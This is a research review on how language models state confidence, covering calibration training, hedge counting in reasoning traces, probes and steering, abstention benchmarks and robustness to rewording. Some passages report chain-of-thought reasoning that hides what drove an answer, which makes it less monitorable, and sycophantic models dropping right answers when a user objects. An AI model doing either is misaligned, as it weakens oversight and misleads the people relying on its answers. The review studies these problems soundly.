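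$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_{\text{after}} \mid x\bigr] = p_{\text{before}}$$

Even a perfect estimate made before the attempt can't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question, a limitation it shares with the difficulty-based estimator that Xia and colleagues simulated. It can still help decide whether to attempt a task or pass it to a person, but a gate on a finished answer or a proposed action needs the estimate made after the attempt.

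CALIBER is a training method, so an operator can't reproduce it with a prompt. The model states a confidence, reasons, answers and states a confidence again. Training rewards the first number for matching the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second for matching whether this attempt succeeded. Finlay and colleagues applied it to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion weights, and tested the later number on mathematics problems:

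| | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Training only for correct answers | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| One confidence, stated before reasoning | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Training only for correct answers raised accuracy but left the stated confidence almost useless for ranking the answers. Reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee informative confidence, although the models that Zeng and colleagues tested had mostly benefited from it. The 30B model that stated its confidence beforehand was almost as well calibrated as CALIBER, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

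These mathematics results are slightly inflated because the team used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to keep. On other tests, CALIBER usually had the lowest ECE, but its ECE was sometimes still large. On SimpleQA, the 7B model got only 5% right and had an ECE of 0.296. Confidence also changed only modestly during reasoning. On tests outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but an operator who acted only on sharp drops would miss most errors.

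### Counting hedges in the reasoning

The reasoning text may be useful even if the final number isn't. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges and checks in a trace, which is the record of a model's reasoning. Checks are phrases such as "let me verify". The method starts from short word lists that several language models suggest, then extends them to fit each model's vocabulary using 90 of its traces. It needs no labels for whether the answers were right. For a trace $T$ with $h(T)$ hedges and $v(T)$ checks, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

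$$\mathrm{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T) + 1}$$

A trace with four hedges and one check has a ratio of 2. With four hedges and seven checks, the ratio falls to 0.5, on the assumption that the model has dealt with some of its doubts. The ratio and the model's stated confidence are then put on a common scale and combined into the full score.

Across seven models and three multiple-choice tests, the full SELFDOUBT score had an average AUROC of 0.79. Stated confidence and the ratio each reached 0.75 alone. Semantic entropy from ten samples reached 0.74 with about ten times the compute. A simpler mix of stated confidence and trace length scored 0.78, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the full score.

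When a trace contained no hedges, its answer was right 96.1% of the time. Such traces were common for some models and rare for others.

| | Traces without a hedge | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
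| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% |
| All seven | 25.4% | 96.1% |

The Gemini figure is based on only seven traces, four of which had right answers, so it mainly shows that the rule was not useful for that model.

Pandey and colleagues then examined the 54 wrong answers among the hedge-free traces. They judged that 30 were grading errors, 16 came from ambiguous questions and eight were real mistakes, which would lower the error rate from 3.9% to 0.58%. But 3.9% is the safer figure, because they did this audit themselves and rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so they couldn't find wrong answers that a faulty answer key had marked right. The eight answers they accepted as mistakes had an average stated confidence of 97.8%, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have caught them either.

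A hedge, on the other hand, is poor evidence that the answer is wrong. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the answers with hedged traces were right. A gate that passed only answers with hedge-free traces would have rejected about 70% of the correct answers. To recover some of them, the researchers added a second stage that scores the hedged traces. The combined system passed 71% of answers, of which 89.7% were right.

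### Why an absence of doubt proves little

A trace can lack hedges for reasons other than the question being easy. In this study, the companies behind Claude, Grok and Gemini supplied summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary may leave out a "maybe" that the model wrote. A prompt that asks for a concise, decisive style could also remove hedges without making any answer more reliable. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but haven't tested it, and they haven't tried the method on open-ended questions or code. An operator who changes the prompt, or whose provider changes how it summarises reasoning, would need to measure the error rate again.

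More fundamentally, a model's written reasoning may omit what led to its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using prompts whose worked examples always had option A as the correct answer. Models leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models also often used a hint in the question without acknowledging it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that an overseer can learn less from it.

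Reasoning text can still help predict errors in these circumstances. SELFDOUBT relies only on a correlation between hedges and errors, so the text doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. But the correlation is most likely to fail when something outside the written reasoning determines the answer, and an operator would see nothing unusual in the text.

### Errors without a drop in confidence

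If a model could detect its mistakes while writing, an agent could stop or go back before they spread. Some agent software tries to achieve this by asking the model for its confidence after every step. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether stated confidence falls at an error and whether a low confidence value leads the model to fix the error.

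The study used four ordinary open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion weights. They made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the model wrote one percentage for that step and another for everything so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so that none were beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first mistake in each remaining attempt without seeing the percentages, which left 2,017 attempts with an identified error. On an existing test with known errors, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

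At the faulty step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence fell by at least 10 points from the previous step at 8.7% of Llama's errors, 1.6% of Qwen's, 0.8% of Mistral's and none of Phi-4's. But Llama's confidence also fell similarly at 4.1% of comparable steps in correct solutions.

The step number alone separated sound from unsound steps better than the models' own reports did, with an AUROC of about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. When Theron compared only steps at the same position, the AUROC of the models' running confidence was between 0.500 and 0.561.

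The two percentages should also have diverged as the steps added up. If each of four steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The models mostly repeated the latest step's figure as their running confidence. At the first error, Qwen's running confidence was on average 9.2 points higher than its step-by-step numbers implied.

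In the second half of the experiment, Theron cut off each attempt just after the faulty step and replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%. The model then continued the attempt eight times. One version of the prompt added a rule telling the model to re-examine its earlier steps if its running confidence was below 50%. Theron repeated the procedure on correct solutions to see how false doubt affected them. The models wrote 27,568 continuations in total. The table shows how many reached the right answer as the inserted confidence changed from 95% to 10%.

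| | After an error | After an error, with the rule | After a sound step | After a sound step, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 23.0% → 38.0% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 89.8% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 16.6% → 32.5% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 76.2% → 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 69.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 3.5% → 38.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 90.3% → 81.2% |

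Inserting doubt made all four models more likely to recover from an error, though most continuations still failed. With the rule in place, three of the models recovered almost as often after a bare "10%" as after a sentence stating that the step contained an error. The number therefore influences what a model writes next, even though the model hardly ever lowers it when it should.

With the rule, Llama rechecked its work in about 92% of continuations, whether or not there was anything to fix, and false doubt made it lose many correct solutions. Qwen also followed the rule loosely. The rule called for re-examination only when confidence was below 50%, but an inserted confidence of exactly 50% triggered it about as often as 10% did.

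Whether an operator should insert doubt depends on how often the flagged steps really are wrong. If doubt adds $G$ to the success rate after an error and subtracts $L$ after a sound step, and a share $\pi$ of the flags are correct, the policy pays off when

$$\pi G - (1-\pi)L > 0 \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; \pi > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For Llama with the rule, $G$ is 15.9 points and $L$ is 22.8, so at least 59% of the flags must be correct. The minimum is 28% for Qwen, 81% for Mistral and about 21% for Phi-4, but the Phi-4 estimate comes from only 25 faulty and 18 sound starting points.

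Llama's drops in confidence are probably not precise enough to meet the requirement. If one step in five contained the first error and the rates above held, only about 35% of the drops would mark a real mistake. An outside checker would also have to be quite precise, because it judges every step. If it had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would interrupt 23% of solutions at least once over five correct steps.

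All four models are small by current standards, none is a reasoning model, and all the problems were mathematical. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, whose non-reasoning models also failed to become steadily better calibrated as they wrote. Theron didn't test whether the same models would spot the errors if they read the solution in a separate prompt. Until someone repeats the test on reasoning models, an operator has little basis for assuming that asking an agent for its confidence after each step will stop it at its first mistake.

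## Where the stated confidence comes from inside the model

The small models that Theron tested kept stating high confidence after they had made a mistake. Either they had no internal signal of the mistake, or they had one and the stated percentage didn't reflect it. A better prompt might help in the second case, because the model would have an internal estimate to report, but it can't do much for a model that has only learned how confident people usually sound.

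Researchers look for such an estimate in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the answer is right. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find out which ones change the output. Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations during a run to test whether that pattern influences the output. All three methods need access to the model's inner workings, so outside researchers can use them only on open models.

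### Signs of a real estimate

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models draw on their confidence when they decide to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-choice questions and put them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The core of the experiment had three steps:

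1. The model chooses an answer, and software computes a confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions.
2. A separate prompt shows the model its own answer and asks it to pick one of ten confidence levels.
3. The model sees the question again, now with a fifth option for abstaining.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from the first step was about ten times stronger as a predictor of these abstentions than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant material. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

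In all four models, the stated confidence from the second step helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and difficulty. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with confidence based on token probabilities, at 0.3 to 0.4. This suggests that the stated level isn't pure imitation, because a phrase chosen only to sound plausible shouldn't predict what the model does later in a different prompt.

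But the estimate that drives abstention can be poor. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. If its answers stayed the same between the two steps, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so a software threshold on them would have selected answers much better. Its stated confidence separated them less well than the token probabilities did, but still influenced whether it abstained.

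Kumaran and colleagues looked for causal evidence by steering Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, and used the average difference in activations between the two sets as the steering pattern. Adding or subtracting this pattern shifted the abstention rate from its normal 28.2% to as low as 7.0% and as high as 66.5%.

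This is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern comes from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it might change whether the model abstains without having much to do with confidence in the facts. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But the model picks the most probable option, so that movement is nearly the same thing as the change in abstention it is supposed to explain.

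Probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence, each well beyond what the other could explain. The activations therefore seem to hold a richer estimate than either measure fully captures. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so Gemma's internal estimate on these questions contains little information about whether its answers are correct.

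The last experiment prompted the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the models in the earlier tests that did not respond to a hundredfold increase in penalties. A threshold may be easier to apply than a penalty, which the model must first convert into a threshold. But GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it was already abstaining half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%.

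*How do LLMs compute verbal confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching and steering to trace where a model keeps its confidence estimate. According to Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the study found that the model stores its verbal confidence at positions next to the answer and retrieves it later, and that this confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. If so, the model forms the estimate around the time it writes the answer, and doesn't invent a number when the user asks for one.

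### Why the number and the accuracy diverge

A model can have an internal estimate of its uncertainty that its stated confidence does not reflect. Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in the activations controls how uncertain a model sounds. This direction correlated only moderately with how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

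Miao and Ungar compared the direction for stated confidence with a direction for accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One prompt asked only for an answer, another only for the model's confidence that it could solve the problem, and a third for both. A probe on Qwen's activations from the answer-only prompt predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The activations therefore carried a good estimate of accuracy even when the prompt didn't ask for one.

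The direction that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain information about when they are likely to be wrong, but their stated confidence does not reflect it.

The geometry alone doesn't establish this. For two directions $u$ and $v$ and activations $h$ with covariance $\Sigma$, the cosine and the correlation between the two estimates are different quantities:

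$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(u^\top h,\, v^\top h) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

The estimates can agree closely even when the cosine is zero, if activations that are high along $u$ also tend to be high along $v$. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The steering results are more convincing. Changing only the strength of a steering pattern moved Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. The model solved the problems in separate runs, so its ability to solve them was the same throughout.

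To compare the model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy, Miao and Ungar computed each as a difference between average activations. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the two directions were mildly aligned in later layers, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for both an answer and a confidence, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for confidence in a separate run.

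The name may be misleading, because the joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution. The researchers also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They could have measured an effect of telling the model to solve the problem. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Yoon and colleagues that confidence stated after reasoning is usually better calibrated.

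To correct the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then steered the model towards stating that estimate. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But an operator who can run the probe could send its estimate straight to the gate without steering the model. Like any confidence given before the attempt, the estimate is also the same for a good answer and a bad answer to the same question.

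### TRAPSBench

If a model detects that it lacks the evidence to answer but answers anyway, a prompt might be enough to change its behaviour. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this on vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. It used a physics simulator to produce 1,404 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case has a definite answer and the other doesn't.

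In some pairs, a wall hides the part of the scene that decides the outcome. In others, the video stops while dice are tumbling or a ball is falling, when tiny differences could still change the result. The remaining pairs keep the full video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that never appears.

The score for each model is

$$\mathrm{PECS} = \mathrm{Acc} \times \max(0,\; \mathrm{AbsRec} - \mathrm{FalseAbs})$$

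Acc is accuracy on answerable cases, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable cases on which the model abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable cases on which it abstains. A model that always abstains scores 0, as does one that never abstains.

The researchers tested 16 models with a standard prompt that didn't mention abstention and a guided prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows the results for seven of the models, with the standard prompt first.

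| | Abstained when unanswerable | Abstained when answerable | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
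| LLaVA-Video 7B | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% | 0.079 → 0.101 |

Across the 14 Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 models, the guided prompt raised correct abstention by a median factor of 2.6 and hardly changed accuracy on the answerable cases. This is one of the strongest results in favour of prompting, since one instruction more than tripled GPT-5 Pro's correct abstentions and added only one false abstention per 100 answerable cases. GPT-5 Pro still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Many of Gemma's extra abstentions were on questions it could have answered.

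To find out whether the models had detected the missing evidence all along, Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B under the standard prompt. They trained each probe to separate answerable from unanswerable cases in one set of pairs, then tested it on another. Across the 12 combinations of training and test sets, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, with the highest value coming from training on videos with a wall and testing on questions with a false premise. These figures are inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination.

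The probes worked about as well when the researchers kept only the cases where the model confidently answered an unanswerable question. Qwen's activations differed between the two versions even when its answers did not show the difference. The result was the same in Gemma and LLaVA, two separately trained model families. A probe can succeed by detecting any consistent difference between two sets of cases, but this difference is unlikely to be just a visual detail because it carries over from hidden collisions to impossible questions.

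The researchers then steered the models towards abstention on answerable videos. These are the abstention rates before and after steering, with steering patterns from the standard prompt:

| | Standard prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

Pramono and colleagues interpret the guided prompt as an output gate. They think it lets an existing internal signal of missing evidence reach the output, rather than teaching the model to recognise missing evidence. They find full gating in Qwen, partial gating in Gemma and none in LLaVA.

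A lower threshold for abstaining would explain Qwen's figures about as well. Going from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 9.5. The same factor would raise a rate of 0.1%, which rounds to 0%, to about 1%, so steering may have multiplied the odds equally under both prompts, from different starting rates. In Gemma, the odds rose by a factor of about 6.6 under the standard prompt and 1.9 under the guided one, the opposite of what a gate would produce. Under either explanation, the prompt seems to change the model's willingness to abstain more than it changes what the model detects.

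The model may also have no single uncertainty signal for a prompt to bring out. In Qwen, steering patterns from videos with a wall, or from questions about details that no video could show, produced abstention on 75% of answerable cases from other sets. Patterns from the other two sets produced it on only 15%. The pattern for interrupted videos worked well on those videos but hardly at all on other sets. An operator who confirms that a prompt brings out one kind of doubt can't assume that it will bring out the others.

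A model can also express doubt in its reasoning and still give an unsupported answer. When the thinking version of Qwen3-VL gave an unsupported answer, its reasoning expressed doubt about 24% of the time. Under the standard prompt, it abstained on 29% of the unanswerable cases, compared with 38% for the ordinary version.

### How chat training distorts the signal

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a broad multiple-choice test to compare six open models before and after instruction tuning. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model.

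Instruction tuning improved accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the ECE of the token probabilities by 0.131. The chat template added another 0.027. The average ECE of the stated percentages also rose, from about 0.39 for the base models to 0.55 after tuning and 0.61 with the template. These values are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four are always wrong.

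They then presented identical answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared under their own name:

| How the prompt asks | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | Extra ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this answer true?" | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points | 0.077 |
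| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points | 0.087 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points | 0.113 |

The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect ownership bias and suggest that a model is more confident in an answer because the model appears to have given it. The researchers put every option into the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen, so placing an answer there was enough to raise confidence.

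An operator can use this finding without retraining anything, by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be right. The resulting percentage should be better calibrated, but probably not much more useful for deciding which answers to accept. The study measured calibration, not whether right answers were rated above wrong ones, and the individual ratings show little separation between the two. Even with the answers attributed to the user, the confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the wording of the prompt.

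Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a further problem in three small open models trained to reason. On mathematics problems, each model gave nearly all its answers, right or wrong, one of a few high confidence values, and gave fewer than 5% of them a confidence below 50%.

The obvious remedy is to reward the model for accurate confidence. A common reward, with $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ for the stated confidence, is

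$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The part subtracted is the Brier score for a single answer, so honesty is the best policy, but reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Wang and colleagues show that the pressure to change how often the model states a value $c_i$ is proportional to how often it already does:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating $c_i$, $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for it, $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward. If the model outputs "30%" once in 1,000 attempts, the training pressure toward that answer is at most 0.001, even if 30% is the right number. One model trained this way was 39% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence fell by only about 10%.

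### What more training can repair

A defender of stated confidence can reply that these results show the limits of ordinary chatbots, and that developers could train models to state their confidence more accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, did this for factual questions with the same reward. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that gave its average accuracy of 35.8% as its confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's stated confidence did distinguish better answers from worse ones. The share of errors given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

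Prompting lowered ECE much less than training did. In a comparison across five sets of questions, asking the untrained model whether its answer was true lowered ECE only from 0.357 to 0.340, while the trained model reached 0.036. Rescaling the untrained model's numbers with labelled data lowered ECE to between 0.166 and 0.185, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%.

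Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. They then used a probe on the activations around the marker to decide whether to look up more information. This combination flagged 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training, and about 83% of its flags were correct.

One paper argues that training the final confidence number sharpens a signal that the model already had. In its measurements, the change was concentrated at the token for the number, and the overall structure of the activations stayed almost the same. This fits the evidence from probes, but it isn't conclusive, because the training used labels for right and wrong answers and the model may also have learned which kinds of question it tends to fail.

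Wang and colleagues tackled the narrow range of values by adding a stage before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set a target confidence halfway between the share that were right and the verdict on the particular answer. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then balanced the training examples so that the model practised every value equally often. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which they trained only on mathematics:

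| | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Preparatory stage only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination was best on every measure, so training can clearly fix many of the problems that remain with prompting, but the improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On those subjects, the preparatory stage alone nearly halved the calibration error but made the ranking of answers worse. Even with both stages, the AUROC was 0.713 and only about 46% of the answers were right, so a strict gate would probably discard a larger share of correct answers than the half lost in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

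Both studies used questions whose answers software could check, and neither establishes a limit on how often the trained signal misses an error. Guo and colleagues accept that coding and multi-step tasks may need different markers for different kinds of failure. An agent's actions are also harder to label, because the harm from a deleted file or a mistaken payment may appear only much later. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't train it this way and has to rely on whatever signal the developer left in it.

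## How the signal changes with wording, pressure and setting

An operator who can't retrain a model usually fits a threshold to its stated confidence using one prompt, one release of the model, and test questions whose answers nobody disputes. Later, a colleague edits the prompt, users dispute the answers, and the provider replaces the model. The threshold stays valid only if the same answer to the same question still gets roughly the same confidence after these changes. This property, called robustness, is separate from calibration. A model that states 80% for everything is perfectly robust, even if it is poorly calibrated. A model may also be well calibrated under one wording and ten points too confident under another.

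### Rewording the request

Xia and colleagues, who simulated the estimator that looked only at a question's difficulty, also measured robustness in real models. Using factual questions in English, they asked for a confidence in seven ways:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Scale | A probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10 |
| Key term | "Confidence" or "certainty" instead of "probability" |
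| Verbal format | Thirteen phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", or the same phrases as a lettered list |

A separate test used ten versions of the earlier instruction to answer the question, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", with different requests to be brief.

For $N$ answers and $M$ prompts, with $c_{ij}$ for the confidence in answer $i$ under prompt $j$, the robustness score is

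$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}(c_{i1}, \dots, c_{iM})$$

The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's stated confidence across wordings, so a model whose confidence never changes scores 1. The average score was 0.986 when the answer prompt varied and 0.913 when the confidence request varied. A model that replied 80%, 90% and 100% to three wordings of every request would score 0.918.

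The first result favours stated confidence. On two of the four question sets, stated confidence scored 0.99, while the probability of the answer's own tokens and "is this answer true?" scored only 0.93 to 0.95 under the same changes to the answer prompt. Two other signals based on token probabilities also scored 0.99. But the score covers only the cases in which the answer kept its meaning, and on PopQA about 36% of the rewordings changed the answer itself.

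Some of the variation in the second test comes from converting phrases to numbers. The highest phrase, "almost certain", counts as 95%, so a model that writes "100%" can't express the same confidence in words, and a gate set at 96% would block every answer given as a phrase. The printed "certainty" prompt also asks for a number from 0 to 10, although the description says 0 to 1. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones, and their replies to the numerical requests agreed more closely with one another than with their replies in phrases.

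Confidence can vary widely between wordings even with an average of 0.913. The standard deviation is at most half the gap between the highest and lowest values, so an average deviation of 0.087 means that, for at least some answers, two wordings gave numbers 17 or more points apart. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. In the other test, a large Mistral model gave the same correct answer, titanium, under all ten answer prompts, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

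Confidence estimates that scored well on the usual measures were not reliably more robust. Across models and ten methods of estimating confidence, robustness had a correlation of 0.02 with the Brier score and −0.33 with AUROC, so methods that ranked answers better tended to be less robust. This is probably because a method that gives almost every answer the same confidence produces steady estimates but ranks answers poorly.

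Stated confidence also changed little when the answer changed. Xia and colleagues compared the numbers for two different answers to the same question, after allowing for the variation among answers that mean the same thing. The average gap was 0.089 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0.084 when both were right or both were wrong. When the model was asked "is this answer true?" instead, the gaps were 0.347 and 0.231. It looks as if rewording the request can move a stated percentage about as much as replacing a wrong answer with a right one, though the gap and the standard deviation aren't quite the same measure.

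### A small shift at the threshold

Suppose a gate passes answers with at least 90% confidence. Out of 100 answers, 50 have a confidence of 95%, 30 have 90%, and 20 have 80%, so 80 pass. An edit to the prompt then lowers every confidence by two points. The 30 answers at 90% drop to 88%, so only 50 pass. The robustness score over the two wordings is 0.99, and ECE changes by at most 0.02, but 30% of the decisions are different.

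For a threshold $\tau$ and a uniform drop of $\delta$, the share of decisions that change is

$$P(\tau \le c < \tau + \delta)$$

The effect of a small drop in stated confidence therefore depends on how many cases lie just above the threshold. Stated percentages make the problem worse because models favour round numbers, as Michael and colleagues found, and people tend to set thresholds at round numbers too. A threshold of 87% would still have worked after the two-point drop, but not after a change of wording that turned 90% into 85%. So an operator should rerun the labelled test after any edit to the prompt, even one that seems cosmetic.

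### When a user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested it in *Certainty robustness* with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, without evidence in either case.

| | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Lost / corrected | Right after "You are wrong!" | Lost / corrected |
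|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 / 7 | 166 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 / 6 | 114 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 / 10 | 49 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 / 12 | 77 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the milder challenge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% of its right answers after the blunter one. Adding "Are you sure?" to an agent as a simple safety check would have turned 12 of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong for every wrong one it fixed.

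In a third copy of the conversation, Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence from 1 to 100. They added the number to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. They describe Gemini, which scored 13,795, as the best calibrated, but a model with Gemini's accuracy would score 13,800 by stating 100 every time. The score is no evidence, then, that Gemini was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that gave way most, both scored higher than they would have by always stating 100.

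The size of these effects depends on how the challenge is worded. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises sycophancy benchmarks for fixing the number of turns and the content of the objection. Earlier work had found that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. Real users vary their wording much more than these benchmarks do. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) alone uses 20 forms of pressure, including claims that the user has professional training or that colleagues agree.

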